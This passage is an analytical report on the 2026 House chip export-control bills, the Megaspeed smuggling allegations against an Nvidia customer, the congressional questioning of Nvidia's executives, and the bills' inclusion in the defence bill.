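On 2 April, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State who had signed the February letter, introduced the MATCH Act, a bill with much the same plan. US officials would first seek matching controls from allies. If that failed, the United States would close the gaps itself, partly through rules covering foreign machines made with American technology.

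On 16 April the House Select Committee on China endorsed the bill in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), and HFAC approved the bill six days later. The April report cannot have inspired the bill, because a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) is dated 27 March. The October report is a much more likely source, since it had recommended both countrywide controls and unilateral action if diplomacy failed.

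The order of events also varies for the other bills that HFAC or the full House approved in 2026:

| Bill | Introduced | Vote | Select Committee's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | 2 April 2026 | HFAC, 36–8 | Recommended the approach in October 2025 and the bill in April 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH | 18 December 2025 | HFAC, 42–2, one present | Moolenaar cosponsored it; the April 2026 report endorsed it |
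| Chip Security | 15 May 2025 | HFAC, 42–0 | Recommended location checks in April 2025; both leaders cosponsored the bill |
| Remote Access Security | 7 April 2025 | House, 369–22 | Moolenaar cosponsored it; the April 2026 report endorsed it |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips | 28 November 2025 | HFAC, 43–1 | Recommended paying whistleblowers in April and October 2025 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft | By April 2026 | HFAC approved it | Investigated the copying of models; Moolenaar endorsed the bill |

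MATCH had the most opposition of the five bills with a recorded vote count. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that industry groups and the White House had raised concerns about new limits on equipment. HFAC approved a milder version than the sponsors had first proposed, according to Lokmat Times. The toolmakers could lose a lot of revenue, and their Chinese rivals could benefit by gaining their former customers. The Select Committee had answered in October that China was trying to replace foreign machines anyway, and that broad controls would force it to replace all of them at once.

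### AI OVERWATCH

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act six days after Moolenaar's H200 letter. The bill requires a licence for chips above one performance threshold and bans sending chips above a higher one to China or other countries of concern. Meeks said the ban would keep out Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least two years. The H200 falls between the thresholds, so BIS could still license it, but HFAC and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review the sale, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

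Congress could then block the licence by passing a joint resolution. Mast modelled this on the review of foreign arms sales, which dates to 1976, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The president could veto the resolution, so a president who wanted a sale could usually still get it, but the review would delay the sale and make it public.

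David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that said the bill would handicap Trump in dealing with China. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, feared that a review at the end of the licensing process would hold up production, and suggested moving it to the start. He voted present. Andy Barr and Young Kim belong to both committees. Barr voted against the bill without explaining why, while Kim was an original cosponsor. Meeks wanted to ban the H200 outright and had introduced his own bill to do so, but he supported Mast's compromise. Mast said his amended text drew partly on technical advice from the administration.

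The Select Committee later recommended the SCALE Act alongside AI OVERWATCH. The SCALE Act would tie export limits to China's own production, much as Moolenaar had proposed in August 2025.

### Smuggling, cloud access and copied models

The Chip Security Act has the clearest link to a Select Committee report. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican on HFAC, introduced it a month after *DeepSeek Unmasked*. FDD Action (2026) lists Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi among the original cosponsors. The bill would require location checks on advanced chips and make chipmakers report suspected diversion. The Commerce Department would also study other ways to stop smuggling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

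One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less because network congestion can also cause delay. Nvidia has objected that hackers could exploit built-in tracking or shut-off features. That objection is stronger against a remote off switch than against a timing test.

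Even a perfect location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. The Select Committee's April 2026 report cited news reports that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by the New York Republican Michael Lawler, would allow BIS to require licences for cloud computing but would not oblige it to. Lawler introduced the bill nine days before *DeepSeek Unmasked* was published, with Moolenaar as an original cosponsor. The House passed it under suspension of the rules on 12 January 2026.

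Moolenaar's position on cloud access hardened. In August 2025 he wanted to let Chinese customers rent chips up to the rolling threshold, with identity checks. The April 2026 report called for a ban on cloud access for Chinese entities, enforced through licensing. In June he and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed another bill that would require American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reported.

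HFAC approved the two remaining bills along with MATCH on 22 April. One of them, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report export violations to BIS. The Select Committee had repeated its call for such a programme seven weeks earlier.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would authorise sanctions for copying American AI models. The House Select Committee on China had urged Congress to treat unauthorised distillation as industrial espionage, though it had not recommended this bill by name. It cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The committee also traced Chinese businesses that resell access to American AI, including one that supplied more than 70 smaller resellers. Its proposed definition of illicit distillation was so broad that it could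 cover someone who had only broken a company's terms of service, without using a false identity or getting around any technical barrier.

In July, senators prepared to put the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security bills into their version of the NDAA (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Chinese embassy objected that such measures would disrupt supply chains. On 27 August, a coalition wrote to Speaker Johnson and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, urging them to use the same defence bill to strengthen controls on chips and equipment (Foundation for American Innovation, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, 2026).

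## The joint Nvidia inquiry and the defence bill, November and December 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the chip bills' best chance of becoming law was the annual defence bill, and Nvidia was lobbying against them. On 29 October, the New York Times published a report that led the two committees to question Nvidia together. The report said US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a senior executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. She had also developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. Megaspeed runs data centres and had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and US officials were looking into whether it had diverted some of them to China.

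### The suspicions about Megaspeed

Either the spying allegation or the smuggling allegation could be true without the other. Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang might have given her insight into President Trump's thinking on AI before his talks with Xi Jinping, according to The New Indian Express' *China denies spying on Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). Officials had reportedly briefed Trump on the findings about a year earlier, and he chose not to act. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the report as "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear China. Alice Huang was in Beijing, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026), so the committees could not easily question her.

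The smuggling allegation matters more for export controls. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking any rules and says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia carried out inspections and reviews over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia said the allegations "were thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

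An inspection can confirm that chips are in a data centre on the day of the visit, but not that they will stay there. It also may not reveal who is renting them.

Senate Democrats questioned whether Commerce had completed its investigation of Megaspeed. In a letter of 11 November, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they wrote that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. They also cited reports that the investigation had changed after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce officials. If those reports are right, Nvidia helped weaken the investigation that it later said had cleared Megaspeed.

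### From a private briefing to sworn testimony

On 4 November Mast, Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked Jensen Huang for a private briefing on his contacts with Alice Huang and Nvidia's protections against foreign espionage, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). They asked for an answer by 11 November and proposed to meet a week later, EconoTimes' *House Chairs Ask Nvidia CEO to Brief Them* (2026) reported.

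Each of the three committees could contribute something different to the inquiry. The Select Committee had been collecting Nvidia's records since 2025. HFAC had a clear legal right to ask for BIS's licensing files, and the Intelligence Committee oversees the agencies that had investigated Alice Huang.

Nvidia opened its own investigation on 8 November, after Huang told the company that the relationship had been intimate. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, the day his answer to the committees was due, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Nvidia announced it the next day without giving a reason.

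The three chairmen wrote again on 12 November, this time also to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS. Their inquiry now covered the regulator as well as the company. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), they called the affair "a prime example" of why Congress should add the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH and Remote Access Security bills to the NDAA.

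The Megaspeed affair supports some of these bills better than others. The Chip Security Act's location checks and reporting duty are obvious responses to the suspicions about the company, and the Remote Access Security Act could cover renting chips in data centres like Megaspeed's. But AI OVERWATCH mainly restricts sales to China, and Nvidia had sold these chips to a company in Singapore. MATCH deals with chipmaking equipment, which has nothing to do with Megaspeed.

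On 17 November the chairmen announced that Huang and Teter had agreed, without a subpoena, to transcribed interviews, in which members and staff question a witness in private and keep a verbatim record. The interviews would give the committees a fuller record than a briefing normally provides. The House Select Committee on China's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) gave dates for both men but none for Kessler, who could have explained what BIS had done about Megaspeed.

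The administration also responded to the affair. By 16 November the Commerce Department had released a rule to close a loophole in the AI chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response. The chairmen had written to Kessler only four days earlier, so their letter probably did not prompt the rule, though publicity about the affair may have. The US government then blacklisted Megaspeed, according to CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

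Huang returned to his post on 23 November, 11 days after Nvidia announced his resignation. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump had called for his return on 22 November. Nvidia said that senior US officials had given the board their views, and that it was confident Huang posed no national security risk. The board continued its investigation, and Nvidia began looking for a chief compliance officer. A new committee of independent directors would oversee the company's compliance with export controls.

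### What Huang said about smuggling and customer checks

Mast and Moolenaar's committees questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. Three days later the chairmen released the 253-page transcript with their own list of 13 highlights. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), they accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security and counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know".

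These totals are hard to interpret without the questions. A chief executive might reasonably not know whether a customer has subsidiaries. It is more surprising that Huang could not explain why Nvidia had stopped selling to a company that had bought billions of dollars of its chips.

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When the committees repeatedly asked whether he stood by that statement, he pointed instead to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures. He said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny that it had occurred, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee presented this as an admission that diversion exists. That overstates the answer it described, because Huang did not confirm the reports, but he had retreated from his 2025 position.

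He conceded less about Megaspeed. According to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), he testified that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence to support the smuggling claims. He also argued that Nvidia cannot easily track its chips, because they go into computers that then pass to data centres and cloud companies, with "too many points of leakages" on the way. This is also a good argument for the location checks in the Chip Security Act, because if the seller cannot track a chip after the sale, checking the buyer's paperwork cannot prove where it ends up.

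Huang also testified that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025. He said he had learned of this only afterwards and did not know why. Yet on 30 October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson told AFP that Megaspeed was like any other regional customer. Nvidia may have stopped the sales for an ordinary commercial reason, or to avoid bad publicity. But if it suspected diversion, the Chip Security Act would have required it to tell the government.

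According to HFAC, Huang said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. Huang also said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, and that he would defer to the US government on military uses. These answers weaken his July 2025 assurance to CNN that there was no need to worry about Chinese military use.

### Blackwell sales and Alice Huang's influence

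Huang told the committees that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. The chairmen highlighted this statement, though it was consistent with Nvidia's long-standing argument for such sales. They also noted that he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwells. That question follows from Moolenaar's January letter about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. Such help would not necessarily mean the chips had been smuggled, because Chinese companies can rent them abroad.

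Huang denied that Alice Huang had tried to influence Nvidia's position on export controls. He testified that she had not lobbied him to oppose tighter controls or to press Trump to allow H200 or Blackwell sales. He said it had never crossed his mind that she might be a Chinese agent.

The committees' summaries differed on her access to Nvidia's business information. On 1 December HFAC wrote that she had "unmonitored access" to Huang's phone and computer at least once. The release three days later said only that she "could have had access". NPR's account of the transcript supports the weaker version. In that account, Huang first said he did not believe she had such access, then acknowledged that he had probably fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices in Shanghai in 2024.

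### Teter's interview

The committees interviewed Teter on 2 December. The transcript they released two days later covered only Huang's interview, so the main account of Teter's testimony is Moolenaar's statement in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: NVIDIA's Top Lawyer Deepens National Security Concerns* (2026).

Moolenaar said Teter could not give straight answers about export compliance and had never heard of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. He also said Teter had contradicted Huang on chip diversion and on the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips, but did not explain how. Moolenaar referred to "the Alice Huang smuggling ring" as though investigators had already proved it existed.

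Huang had told the committees that compliance was Teter's job, but Moolenaar said Teter made conflicting statements about who had the final say on policy and often passed responsibility to subordinates. If that is accurate, the committees may still not know who at Nvidia decides whether a customer is safe to supply.

Nvidia's own investigation also found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, which govern its accounts rather than its exports. The company disclosed this to the Securities and Exchange Commission shortly before the committees released Huang's transcript, and said it would delay its quarterly filing.

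### The Democrats' questions about the administration

Democrats were more interested in Nvidia's relationship with the Trump administration. Meeks pointed out that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project a month before the president allowed H200 sales to China. Huang said the donation was unrelated to the decision, and the timing alone does not prove a connection.

In November Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, had asked Lutnick for records of Nvidia's contacts with officials investigating Megaspeed. They wanted to know whether Nvidia had influenced the case (EconoTimes, *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe*, 2026). They set a deadline of 1 December, the day of Huang's interview.

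Khanna asked Huang how he could make Nvidia less dependent on him, so that a future president would not feel the need to intervene if Huang left. Huang defended not having a chosen successor. He also testified that Vice President JD Vance had told him by phone that the administration was willing to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. The administration was therefore helping Nvidia's chief executive get his job back while the Justice Department was investigating one of the company's largest customers in the region. The chairmen's 13 highlights do not mention Vance's call, the ballroom donation or the H200 decision.

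### The chip bills in the defence bill

Senators had begun adding AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security to the defence bill (NDAA) in July, more than three months before the Megaspeed affair became public. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that, by mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

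Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, warned that corporate profits could override national security. Nvidia had reason to think it could succeed because negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act's provision from the previous year's defence bill.

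This time the provisions survived. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed. Huang testified at a public hearing of Scott's committee the same day. The affair probably made it harder to side with Nvidia, but it cannot explain why the bills were in the negotiations.

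AI OVERWATCH is one of the three bills. The other two are probably MATCH and Chip Security, which senators had grouped with it in July.

| Bill the chairmen asked for | Status after Scott's approval |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH | Included, with a Blackwell ban of at least 18 months |
| Chip Security | Probably included |
| MATCH | Probably included |
| Remote Access Security | Probably not included as a separate bill |

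The ban on Blackwell-class chips appears shorter than the one in HFAC's version, which Meeks had said would keep them out of China for at least two years. If the new ban started at the end of December 2026, it would last until at least the end of June 2028. BIS could still license the weaker H200 case by case.

Congressional leaders had not released the text when Scott gave his approval, so several important details were unclear, including whether it still contained the 30-day congressional review. Without that review, BIS could approve H200 sales before Congress had a chance to object.

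Another question was how far the equipment provisions would restrict servicing. HFAC had already softened the MATCH Act before approving it, and the negotiators could have softened it again.

Remote access was also unsettled. Negotiators could have written limits on it into one of the three bills without including the Remote Access Security Act. If they left out such limits altogether, the Blackwell ban would not cover rentals.

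Bloomberg reported that the text could come out that week, but neither house had yet voted on it. It was unclear whether Trump supported the chip provisions. On 23 November he said that Nvidia should make sure it was meeting its legal obligations under US export controls, but this did not commit him to new rules that would limit his own power to approve sales.
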